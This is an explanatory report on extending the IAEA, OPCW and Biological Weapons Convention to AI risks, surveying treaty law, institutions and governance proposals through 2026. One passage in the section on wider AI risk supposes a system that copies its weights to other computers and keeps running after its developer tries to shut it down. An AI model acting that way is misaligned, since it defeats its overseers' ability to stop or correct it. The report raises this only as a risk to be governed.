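# Extending the IAEA, the OPCW and the Biological Weapons Convention to risks from artificial intelligence

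## The three regimes and the two kinds of AI risk

Three international regimes restrain nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A regime is a treaty together with the institutions and practices around it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, checks that civilian nuclear material is not used in bombs. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 has almost no organisation to support it, though its members meet in Geneva.

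All three regimes deal with technology that has both peaceful and military uses. An enrichment plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a warhead, and a laboratory that grows bacteria for a vaccine could grow them for a weapon. Artificial intelligence (AI) also has both kinds of use, which is why *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studies these regimes for lessons about governing it. Whether the regimes could take on AI themselves depends on the risk in question. People could use AI to make the weapons that the regimes already restrain, or advanced AI could cause a disaster that involves none of these weapons.

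### The International Atomic Energy Agency

States approved the IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, on 23 October 1956, and it entered into force on 29 July 1957. Article II, as reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), directs the Agency to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that nothing it supplies or supervises serves a military purpose. Much of the Agency's work is still promotion. According to Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026), Director General Rafael Grossi opened that September's annual conference by praising cancer specialists who train doctors in Africa, then discussed inspections in Iran and repairs at a Ukrainian nuclear plant under a local truce.

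In the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards. Safeguards are the Agency's system of accounting, monitoring and inspection for checking that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The Agency's founding treaty, the Statute, does not forbid a country to build a nuclear weapon. It lets the Agency apply safeguards to projects it assists, and otherwise where states ask for them. A country's duty to admit inspectors therefore comes from an agreement it has signed, not from IAEA membership alone.

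In 2025, more states had safeguards agreements with the IAEA than were members of it. The IAEA had 181 member states in December, according to ABC 17 News, while its own count showed 191 states with safeguards agreements in force in the middle of the year. Of these, 144 also had an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and access than basic safeguards do.

Two organs make the Agency's policy. Every member has one vote in the General Conference, which meets each September and approves the budget, the admission of new members and any change to the Statute. The Board of Governors, which has 35 members, carries out the Agency's functions and appoints the Director General for a four-year term, with the Conference's approval. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) describes seven decades of argument over Board seats, during which the Board grew from 23 members to 35.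 The outgoing Board designates the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced country in each world region that has none of the ten. In practice, this makes 13. The General Conference elects the other 22 by region for two years. Twelve of the Agency's members belonged to no regional group in September 2026 and so could not sit on the Board.

The Board settles most questions by a simple majority and the size of the budget by two thirds, so no single government can block a decision there. The Board cannot punish a state that it finds has broken its obligations, but it can report the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions and whose five permanent members each hold a veto. Wasil and colleagues recount how this happened with Iran. An Iranian opposition group exposed a secret nuclear programme in 2002, inspectors then found Iran in violation,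 and the Agency's report led to sanctions and eventually to the nuclear deal of 2015.

The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) puts the 2026 regular budget, which members pay for through fixed contributions, at €442.1 million. Members had agreed to hold it at the 2025 level without adjusting for inflation, which cut €51 million from the original two-year proposal. The document also gives a total of €759 million, but about €188 million of that is for work that nobody had yet agreed to fund. Nuclear verification, which covers safeguards, receives €171.4 million, or 39 per cent of the operating part of the regular budget.

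The Agency employs about 2,500 people, around 870 of them in its Department of Safeguards. The IAEA says it regularly sends a core group of about 275 inspectors into the field. According to an IAEA brochure, they have carried out more than 3,000 inspections and other field visits. The IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) reports that 199 of the 1,335 regular professional posts were vacant in June 2025, up from 144 two years earlier, because budget constraints had delayed recruitment.

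### The Chemical Weapons Convention and the OPCW

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997. Its 193 States Parties, the countries legally bound by it, may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they have. The Convention also set up the OPCW to verify compliance, so a country that joins accepts both the ban and inspections, whereas the nuclear regime divides these duties between the NPT and a separate agreement with each state. Like the IAEA, the OPCW supports peaceful uses of its science, which gives countries without a weapons programme a reason to take part.

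All States Parties sit in the Conference of the States Parties, which elects an Executive Council of 41 members. A Director-General manages the daily work. Wasil and colleagues note that governments modelled the OPCW on the IAEA, and the two have similar inspectorates. OPCW inspectors make routine visits to industrial sites, many of which they select using the Schedules, the Convention's lists of chemicals that states must declare. They can also investigate allegations through a fact-finding mission or a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection that one State Party requests of another.

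The OPCW is much smaller than the IAEA, with roughly 500 staff and an annual budget below €100 million, less than a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget. It also has limited means of putting pressure on states. After Syria used chemical weapons and failed to cooperate with inspections, the other members suspended some of its rights and privileges under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The suspension is a real penalty within the organisation, but it may matter little to a government willing to gas its own population.

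### The Biological Weapons Convention

The BWC opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It forbids States Parties to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents and toxins for hostile purposes, along with the means of delivering them. Close to 190 states belong. The ban is as broad as the ban on chemical weapons, but the machinery for implementing it is weaker.

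The BWC has no counterpart to the OPCW, no board or council, and no inspectors. It has only an Implementation Support Unit within the UN's disarmament office in Geneva, with about four staff and a budget in the low millions of dollars. The unit circulates papers, helps to run meetings and manages a scheme that brings experts from developing countries to Geneva. It has no authority to investigate anyone. States exchange information about their own laboratories and outbreaks, largely on trust, and are supposed to settle suspicions through consultation. Negotiations on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001.

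The States Parties make decisions together at an annual meeting and at a review conference, usually held every five years, where they examine how the treaty works and may record shared understandings of it. The next review conference is due in 2027. Delegations work by consensus, so any one of them can hold up the rest. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from talks on strengthening the Convention, records that delegates had formally accepted about 90 per cent of a draft text by the second day of the August 2026 session. Even so, every paragraph would stay provisional until all delegates accepted the whole text.

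The BWC has no inspectors, and the consequences became plain after the Cold War. The Soviet Union, a party to the convention from the start, had run a large secret weapons programme, which defectors revealed. Together with the Iran case, this suggests that inspectors may not be the first to discover a hidden programme, but they can investigate on site once someone raises the alarm, and governments then argue over findings instead of rumours.

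CBW Events partly defends the Convention, noting that biological weapons have not spread in the way many people feared fifty years ago and giving the treaty a major part of the credit. The point is fair, but biological weapons are also hard to control and may harm whoever releases them, and the historical record does not separate the treaty's effect from that of these drawbacks. If AI removes some of the practical difficulty, preventing the spread of biological weapons will depend more on the treaty.

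### Models, weights and compute

A trained AI model is a computer program that has learned its behaviour from examples. During training, engineers feed data to a very large formula full of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure alters the numbers little by little until the output fits the data well. The models behind chatbots learn mainly from text. Others learn from protein or DNA sequences and can propose sequences that do not occur in nature.

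A model's weights are the numbers produced by training, and a large model has many billions of them. They are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone with a copy can run the model, or train it further for another purpose, without asking the company that made it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. They cannot take them back later, because copies are easy to make and nobody keeps a register of who has one.

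Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI, and people measure it in arithmetic operations or in chips multiplied by time. Take 10,000 chips, each of which performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, and run them at full speed for 100 days, or about 8.6 million seconds. The total is

10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 8.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

Training one of the largest models takes a large building full of specialised chips and about as much electricity as a small town, so outsiders have some hope of noticing it. One person putting questions to the finished model uses only a tiny fraction of those resources, and this may look like any other work on a computer.

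### AI-enabled weapons risk and wider AI risk

AI-enabled weapons risk is the risk that AI helps someone design, make or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Diplomats at the BWC are already aware of it. When Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil opened the August 2026 session as its chair, he drew attention to recent reports on the use of AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He spoke of medical opportunities as well as security problems. Making a weapon takes more than designing a virus, but the worry is that a hostile government or group could use similar tools to look for a more dangerous pathogen.

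Wider AI risk is danger from advanced AI that does not involve those weapons, such as loss of human control or large cyberattacks. For example, a company might train a system to carry out long tasks on its own, and the training might give the system an unintended aim. To pursue that aim, the system might copy its weights to computers elsewhere and keep running there after the company tries to shut it down. An inspector would find no uranium, nerve agent or pathogen in such a case.

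Writers on AI more often divide its risks into misuse, where people do harm with AI on purpose, and misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Wasil and colleagues use this division, and point out that more than 20 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged both dangers at a summit in Britain in 2023. The division fits the subject of this report badly, because for the IAEA, the OPCW and the BWC it matters more whether the harm involves a weapon that they already restrict. Criminals who use AI to shut down a hospital's computers, for example, are misusing it, but they need nothing that these regimes cover.

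If it does, the regimes start with two advantages. First, the law is largely in place, because a ban on a weapon still applies when a computer has helped to design it. Second, someone has to build the weapon, which may still require enriched uranium, a precursor chemical or synthetic DNA. Each of these can be a physical chokepoint, meaning a material, machine or service that a weapon maker needs and that others can monitor or withhold. Better control of chokepoints could reduce the risk from AI-enabled weapons without anyone examining an AI model, but it would do nothing about the runaway system in the example above.

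Measures that address the wider risk from AI can also fail to address the weapons risk. If governments inspected every large data centre and licensed the biggest training runs, they might well learn in time that a company was building a dangerous AI system. But they would not detect someone who downloaded published model weights and used them on a few office machines to plan the production of a toxin.

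The parties that need monitoring also differ. IAEA safeguards are meant to detect governments that break their own commitments. But private companies build most of the leading AI models, and one could lose control of a system even if its government complied with every treaty it had signed.

The two risks overlap. Thieves might steal a model's weights to make weapons or to carry out cyberattacks, so guarding the weights helps against both. A system outside human control could also conceivably try to obtain a pathogen. Even so, a measure that works well against one risk may do very little against the other.

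## What "extending" an existing body can mean, and who has proposed it

People who speak of extending the IAEA to artificial intelligence may mean any of four things. The most modest is for the Agency to use AI as a tool in its present work. Software might, for example, search footage from cameras in a reactor hall for the few minutes an inspector should watch. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres (2023) said that other parts of the UN system were already using AI to identify patterns of violence and monitor ceasefires. Such tools may save time, but they don't give the body using them authority over anyone else's AI.

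A body can also apply its present duties and powers to AI-enabled weapons that its treaty's drafters did not foresee. If a chemist used an AI model to invent a nerve agent, the existing ban would cover it, and OPCW inspectors who found it could act without a new treaty. The members might still need to add the chemical to the Schedules.

More ambitiously, members could give the body new powers over AI developers, models or data centres. IAEA inspectors might enter a data centre to check what its chips had computed, or the OPCW might test a chemistry model before its developer released it. Governments have extended an existing treaty to a new problem before, as when the Kigali Amendment of 2016 brought climate-warming gases under the treaty that protects the ozone layer. New powers could address AI-enabled weapons risk, wider AI risk or both, depending on what members asked the body to examine.

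Finally, governments could found a new agency and copy the design of an old one, such as the IAEA. The IAEA itself would keep the same Statute, inspectors and budget.

Extending an existing body's oversight means either giving it new powers or applying its present duties to AI-enabled weapons. Nearly everyone who uses the phrase "an IAEA for AI" wants a new agency, not new powers for the existing one in Vienna. Anyone who wants to give the IAEA the task has to explain how nuclear inspectors would learn to examine computer chips, and why members would pay for it when they already keep inspectors' budgets flat. A supporter of a new agency avoids both problems but has to persuade governments to build an organisation from nothing.

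### The proposals of 2023

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023), by company leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, did much to popularise the idea of an IAEA for AI. By superintelligence they meant future AI far more capable than a system that matches people at most tasks. They wrote that "we are likely to eventually need something like an IAEA" for projects that try to build it. An international authority would oversee every project above a certain threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, limit deployment and set security requirements. Before any such agency existed, companies could start following these rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then impose them. Developers below the threshold would need no licence or audit of this kind.

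OpenAI is plainly proposing to copy the IAEA, since it uses the word "like" and elsewhere in the post calls the authority "a new organization". It suggests that the authority could also back a collective limit on how fast AI capability grows each year, which would make it stronger than the IAEA. The IAEA cannot tell a country how widely to use its power reactors, because national governments and their regulators make decisions of that sort in nuclear energy.

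Three weeks later, at a press briefing on false information online, a reporter asked Guterres whether the UN should bring world leaders together to discuss AI. The transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, records him saying that he would favour an AI agency "inspired by" the IAEA. In reply to another question, he called the IAEA a "very solid, knowledge-based institution" with some regulatory functions, "even if limited", which suggests that its expertise attracted him as much as its inspections. He added that only member states, not the UN Secretariat, could create an AI agency.

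Guterres was more specific on 18 July 2023, when the Security Council held its first debate on AI. He welcomed calls from some member states for "a new United Nations entity" and said it could be modelled on the IAEA, on the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for air travel, or on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research and has no power to regulate. A government could therefore support his idea while wanting only a regular scientific report.

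In the same speech he gave three reasons why AI would be hard to govern: powerful models were already available to the public, private companies led the field to an unusual degree, and AI tools, unlike nuclear material or chemical and biological agents, could move around the world with very little trace. The last point matters for the existing inspectorates because much of their work is counting and locating physical things.

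Guterres set up an expert group in October 2023 (United Nations, *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). In 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which released its first global assessment in July 2026. Of Guterres's three models, the UN has so far followed the climate panel most closely.

The Elders, a group of former heads of state and senior officials, warned in May 2023 that the AI industry could not be left to regulate itself, and called for a new international AI safety body. Their chair repeated the call after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, in *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*.

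### Academic work and a draft treaty

Researchers have mostly treated the three regimes as sources of lessons. According to Wasil and colleagues, a future AI body might balance the leading AI powers against the other regions, as the IAEA's Board does for nuclear technology, and reward members with safe and useful applications of AI. They also list other scholars' proposals, including a joint international project to develop the most advanced AI, an institution to set standards and monitor compliance, and one to certify national regulators. None of these proposals would give the IAEA, the OPCW or the BWC a new task.

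Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, asked how governments could check compliance with rules on training AI with thousands of specialised chips. Baker found that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. Inspections to check that countries were not building bombs covered only research reactors at first, and later all of a country's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspection of their intermediate-range missiles before they accepted it for long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI that has the legal authority to close its gaps quickly once governments want them closed. Either the IAEA or a new agency could follow this advice.

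The most detailed proposal to copy an existing body is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with the same three organs as the OPCW: a conference of all parties, an executive council and a technical secretariat. The council would have 15 members, compared with 41 at the OPCW, and five of the seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, who would have no veto.

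The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that the training run in the earlier example would exceed 86 times over. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance, and the agency could monitor them and order a pause. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility open to inspectors. The director-general could change some thresholds at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

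Proposals that copy an existing body's rules sometimes change them. The draft treaty, for example, would make challenge inspections easier to block than they are under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Convention lets an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it, while the draft treaty would require a majority of its council to vote for one.

If Anyone Builds It also explains why the draft creates an agency. The IAEA was more than ten years old when governments agreed the NPT, so they could give it the job of checking compliance. No equivalent body exists for AI. This history is accurate, but the NPT also greatly enlarged the IAEA's work, and a treaty on AI could in principle give new work to the IAEA or the OPCW in the same way, if the body's mandate allowed it to accept.

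### The nearest thing to a proposal for new powers

OpenAI, Guterres and the draft treaty all take an existing body as a model, but none of them asks that body's members to give it responsibility for AI. A full proposal for new powers would have to name the organisation, the companies or machines it could inspect, and the legal step by which states would agree to those powers. Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, came closest in July 2026, but his proposal concerned a different part of the UN.

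Accascina argues that the UN deals with AI only after it has left the laboratory. It issues ethical guidance, studies the effects on society and looks for uses that help poorer countries, but it has almost no presence where companies build and test the most advanced models. No multilateral body employs technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work, and no shared system exists for reporting incidents across borders. The British and American governments test leading models before release, under voluntary agreements with the companies, and he asks why the other 191 states should go without the same assurance. He was writing soon after the White House had suspended access to Anthropic's most capable model and then allowed its release to about a hundred American institutions. He points out that one government had decided who could use a technology whose effects people everywhere would feel.

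Accascina proposes that the UN set up a small, permanent evaluation unit as part of UN80, its current reform programme. The UN would build the unit from existing resources, such as the International Computing Center, which provides computing services to UN organisations. It would then invite the AI companies to extend to the unit the agreements they already honour in London and Washington. Accascina writes that this "does not require a new agency on Day 1", which leaves room for one later.

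The plan would give an existing organisation new work inside AI companies, which is more than OpenAI or Guterres asked of an existing body. But the unit could not stop a company from refusing the invitation, or from withdrawing when an evaluation became inconvenient. Accascina thinks companies would take part because a UN credential would reassure markets and governments beyond the two that now test their models, and might spare them a separate deal with each country. That is plausible for a company with customers worldwide, but a company whose model is likely to do badly would have less reason to cooperate.

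Accascina cites the IAEA as a precedent. He recalls that in 1953 the United States and the Soviet Union dominated nuclear technology and an international inspectorate looked politically impossible, yet the Agency existed by 1957. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the IAEA's founding did not open either power's weapons plants to inspectors, and the NPT later required safeguards only of states without nuclear weapons. Most frontier AI comes from the United States and China, as Accascina says, so an AI inspectorate that exempted the leading powers in the same way would miss the laboratories that matter most.

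### The autumn of 2026

On 16 September 2026, AFP reported that a candidate to succeed Guterres as UN chief had revived the nuclear comparison by calling for AI regulation akin to that of nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026), published a day later, cites nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that the world has governed before. Ahmet Üzümcü led the OPCW from 2010 to 2018.

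The heads of several AI companies then addressed the Security Council on 23 September. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for agreements that ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification, and an international system for reporting serious incidents. The ban overlaps with the BWC, so its members could meet part of his request by applying their existing duties. They could not meet the request for better verification this way, because the BWC has no inspectors.

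At the same meeting, the United States opposed any global regulatory body, and its representative wanted cooperation to focus on sharing good practice. President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, as The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* reports. Taken at face value, this position rules out a new agency and new powers for an existing one, but it leaves more room for applying the weapons bans that the United States has already accepted.

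Critics of the nuclear comparison also tend to assume that the proposal is for a new body. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru, in *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), that governments were unlikely to create one because the spread of AI is hard to control. The headline's phrase, "an analogue of the IAEA", is clearer than the English one. Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian-language summary of an essay in the American journal of that name, notes that Altman still often cites the IAEA when asked how to regulate AI. The essay treats nuclear control as an inspiration for AI governance but warns against using it as a ready template.

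Guterres has become less specific about institutions. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, he asked governments to establish a multilateral framework by 2027, with independent and credible oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). That wording could fit a new agency, an existing one or a panel of outside experts.

Governments can still found new organisations. By November, 38 states had signed the agreement for a World AI Cooperation Organization, for which China acts as depositary. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* lists its tasks as exchanging technology, coordinating national strategies and running joint projects, and does not mention inspection. The UN General Assembly scheduled an informal meeting on AI for 15 December to build support for a further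 round of talks in May 2027. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes an emerging division of labour in which the UN coordinates, standards bodies write technical requirements, national governments enforce the law, and independent evaluators check compliance. That arrangement so far includes no international inspectorate, either at the IAEA or the OPCW or as a new body.

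## What the treaties already cover

The chemical and biological weapons conventions already ban many weapons that AI could help to make. The powers to inspect are much narrower than the bans, and none of the three regimes covers wider AI risk. This coverage follows from the wording of the treaties, which also sets the mandates of the IAEA and the OPCW, meaning each body's tasks and powers.

### Atomic energy in the IAEA Statute

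The IAEA's Statute, reprinted in full in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), ties almost all of the Agency's work to atomic energy. Article III lets the Agency encourage nuclear research, supply materials, set safety standards and apply safeguards. Safeguards apply to whatever the Agency has supplied, including equipment and information, and otherwise only on request. States that have made an arrangement with each other can request safeguards on it, and a single state can request them on its own activities "in the field of atomic energy". A government acting alone therefore could not use this article to invite inspectors into an AI laboratory.

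Article XII of the IAEA Statute lets inspectors examine a reactor's design, require the operator to keep records, and see the places, people and data they need to account for nuclear material and check that a project has no military use. The right to see data is limited to those purposes, which restricts its use for AI: an inspector could read the logs of software that tracks fuel in a reactor hall, but not the logs of a chatbot company.

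The promise in the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons also covers a bomb that a state designs with the help of AI.

### The general purpose criterion

Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and military preparations to use them. It also forbids States Parties to assist, encourage or induce "anyone", "in any way", to do what the Convention prohibits (Federation of American Scientists, *Article I*).

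Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any toxic chemical, or any precursor used to make one, is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has types and quantities that fit that purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. Chlorine, for example, is lawful at a waterworks but is a weapon in an artillery shell. This rule, known as the general purpose criterion, applies whether or not the treaty lists the chemical, and regardless of the chemical's origin or how it was made.

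Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Schedules identify the chemicals that states must declare and inspectors may check. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that any chemical intended for use as a weapon counts as one, whether or not it is on a Schedule. In 2018, attackers in England poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, with a Novichok nerve agent that was not yet on the Schedules. Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI* notes that States Parties took more than a year to add it. Until then, its use as a weapon was already banned, but it was not subject to the routine declarations and inspections that depend on the Schedules.

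The Chemical Weapons Convention binds states, so it relies on national laws to reach everyone else. Article VII, as reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each State Party to forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything the Convention forbids the state to do. The state must make such acts crimes, including when its citizens commit them abroad.

### Biological agents of any origin

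The BWC applies a similar test to biological agents and toxins. Article I, in a copy from Kenya's interior ministry (2024), covers them "whatever their origin or method of production" if their types and quantities have no peaceful justification. It also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use them for hostile purposes. The International Committee of the Red Cross notes in *The Biological Weapons Convention* that the article includes toxins made by chemical synthesis as well as those from living organisms. The same test applies to a virus whose genome was proposed by an AI model.

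The BWC's ban on assistance is narrower than that of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article III of the BWC forbids a State Party to transfer banned agents or weapons to any recipient, but for other kinds of help it names only states, groups of states and international organisations. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans assistance to "anyone". Advice to a terrorist group is therefore harder to fit under the BWC's ban.

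Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention partly fills this gap. It requires each State Party to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the development and production of the banned items anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, according to the text recorded by the University of Oregon. Unlike Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the article does not mention criminal law, so governments have more room to decide what is necessary.

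### How far an organisation's powers stretch

A ban on a weapon does not by itself entitle an international organisation to enforce it. The leading case on an organisation's powers concerns the World Health Organization (WHO). Its members asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would break international law, given the effects on health and the environment. The Court found, by 11 votes to 3, that it could not give an opinion (*Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*, 1996).

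The full opinion of the International Court of Justice (1996) sets three conditions for an organisation's request for an advisory opinion. The UN must have authorised the organisation to ask, the question must be a legal one, and it must arise within the scope of the organisation's activities. The WHO met the first two but not the third. The judges reviewed the 22 functions in the WHO's constitution and accepted that these let it deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons and take preventive measures. But the effects on health would be the same whether an attack was legal or illegal, so the WHO did not need to judge its legality. The members had also argued that the only real treatment for nuclear war was to prevent it. The Court replied that the WHO could take only preventive steps within its functions.

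Under the principle of speciality, an international organisation has only the powers that its members gave it for particular purposes, whereas a state may act on any subject. The doctrine of implied powers softens this limit by also allowing an organisation powers that its treaty does not mention but that are essential to its duties. The International Court of Justice applied this doctrine to the UN in 1949, in a case about injuries to people in the UN's service.

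Under these rules the OPCW could surely hire AI specialists and buy software to check declarations, because both would help it do its existing work. A power to enter an AI company's offices and test its models is much harder to imply, because the States Parties spelled out which sites inspectors may visit and on what terms. A supporter could argue that inspectors cannot do their job if weapon designers have moved to computers that inspectors may not see, but that argument is weaker. The Court quoted its predecessor as saying that an organisation may exercise its functions to the full only where its founding text imposes no restriction.

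The Court also relied on the WHO's position as a UN specialised agency with its own sector. The IAEA and the OPCW are not specialised agencies, so this part of the reasoning applies less directly to them, but the principle of speciality applies to every international organisation. Apart from a small support unit, the BWC has no organisation that could hold implied powers, so its members have to act through their own governments and meetings.

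### A toxic chemical on no list

If a government's chemists ask an AI model for a new nerve agent, make it and load it into shells, the agent is a chemical weapon under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even if it isn't on the Convention's Schedules of controlled chemicals. The ban binds every State Party. In the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Compendium on Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (2025), Marc-Michael Blum writes that developing and producing chemical weapons breaches the Convention "whether or not it is supported by AI".

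The Schedules guide many of the inspectors' routine visits, so a plant that makes only the new agent might never receive one. Blum thinks the Convention's verification tools work best later, once a state has to fill and store munitions and train its troops. Another State Party could request a challenge inspection earlier, but would first need a reason to suspect the plant.

Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development of chemical weapons as well as their production. If a government designs an agent in order to make it, the better reading is that the design work already counts as development, because the word would add little if it covered only what happens after a chemist has made the substance. Lawyers could disagree, since a molecular structure on a screen is not yet a chemical. For the purposes of industrial inspection, Article II defines production as formation through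 a chemical reaction, and its definition of a weapons production facility depends on the chemicals that flow through the equipment. Under these definitions, designing an agent on a computer is not production, and the computer is not a production facility.

The same design could be lawful if it were made for a different purpose. Blum describes a thought experiment by the drug company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, whose AI model generated 40,000 molecules from a template based on the nerve agent VX. One of the company's partners was a Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical weapons, and the company kept the molecules secret. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits research and protection, so this list did not breach it, though an identical list made for a weapons programme probably would.

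A state could also claim that its new chemical was for the police. The Convention permits the use of toxic chemicals for law enforcement, and it defines a riot control agent as a chemical not listed in any Schedule that causes irritation or disabling effects that soon wear off. Blum expects that states may take more interest in irritants and incapacitating drugs, and could disguise the work as research on riot control or medicine. The test of types and quantities helps to challenge such claims, since police do not need tonnes of a sedative in artillery shells, but it helps less while the project involves only a few grams in a laboratory.

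### A state that trains a model to design pathogens

A state does not break the Biological Weapons Convention merely by owning an AI model that helps someone invent a biological agent. The model is neither an agent nor a toxin, and it is hard to call it "equipment" because that part of Article I covers equipment designed to use an agent, such as a sprayer.

If the state trained the model as a step towards a weapon, however, the training would be part of developing the weapon, which Article I bans directly, even if the state's scientists had not yet grown anything. The state might say that it wanted the model for vaccines. Predicting how a virus might escape immunity can help researchers prepare a better vaccine, but someone else could use the same prediction to make the virus more dangerous.

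Inspectors or other governments could at least ask why a laboratory needed 100 kilograms of anthrax, but a computer file has no comparable quantity. To settle a dispute over a file, lawyers would need evidence of intent, such as military orders or a production plan, and the BWC gives nobody the power to look for it.

Two papers written for a 2025 competition for young biosecurity researchers reach opposite conclusions about the BWC's definition of biological weapons. Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025), in *The INTENT Framework*, call it "resilient and future-proof" because it depends on intent rather than on a particular technology. *Redefining Biological Weapons* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2025) argues that new technology is outpacing the definition and leaving an "accountability vacuum". Bijl and her colleagues' view fits the treaty text better in the case of a state trying to make a pathogen.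 *Redefining Biological Weapons* also proposes extending the BWC to damage to infrastructure and to combined cyber and biological threats. Some of these would fall outside the existing definition because they involve no agent or toxin.

### A company that releases weights

If a company publishes the weights of a chemistry model and a stranger uses them to plan the production of sarin, the treaties cover the stranger's conduct more clearly than the company's. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges states to make chemical weapons work a crime. Neither that convention nor the Biological Weapons Convention directly binds the company, whose legal position depends on the criminal law of the countries with jurisdiction over it.

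That law should include the ban on assisting anyone, because states must forbid companies from doing whatever the Convention forbids states from doing. A prosecutor could argue that the weights helped the stranger and that "in any way" is broad enough to cover them. The defence would answer that assisting someone implies some awareness of what they are doing, since otherwise every publisher of a chemistry textbook would be at risk of prosecution.

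National laws differ on how aware a person must be to be liable for assisting. Kiribati's 2006 act, available on PacLII, an online library of Pacific law, makes it an offence to assist intentionally or recklessly. Under such a law, a developer whose tests showed that its model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent would be at greater legal risk than one whose tests had found nothing. Probably neither would be liable under a statute that required intent.

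A company can also operate in several countries. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a state to pursue its citizens abroad but not its companies, because it mentions only natural persons. India's *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (Indian Kanoon, 2000) goes further and applies to foreign branches and subsidiaries of Indian companies. Some states have not fully enacted even the basic laws. The OPCW (2024) found that 149 States Parties, or 77 per cent, had full penalties for offences involving chemical weapons, and 131 had fully extended their laws abroad.

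Whether the BWC requires governments to control the release of a biology model's weights depends on how one interprets the duty to "prohibit and prevent" in Article IV. It could be read to require control of dangerous weights, since a government cannot prevent misuse once copies have spread. Another possible reading is that the article concerns agents and weapons and leaves each government to choose its own measures. A contributor to Pacific Forum argues that openly shared models are largely free of any enforceable commitment against harmful use. That is broadly true of rules written for AI, but criminal laws may still apply to people who release or misuse a model.

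The OPCW's experts have not tried to resolve such questions. OPCW's *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of slides on the group's findings, describes their assessment as purely scientific and technical, with political considerations left to the Director-General and the States Parties.

### An AI system in nuclear command

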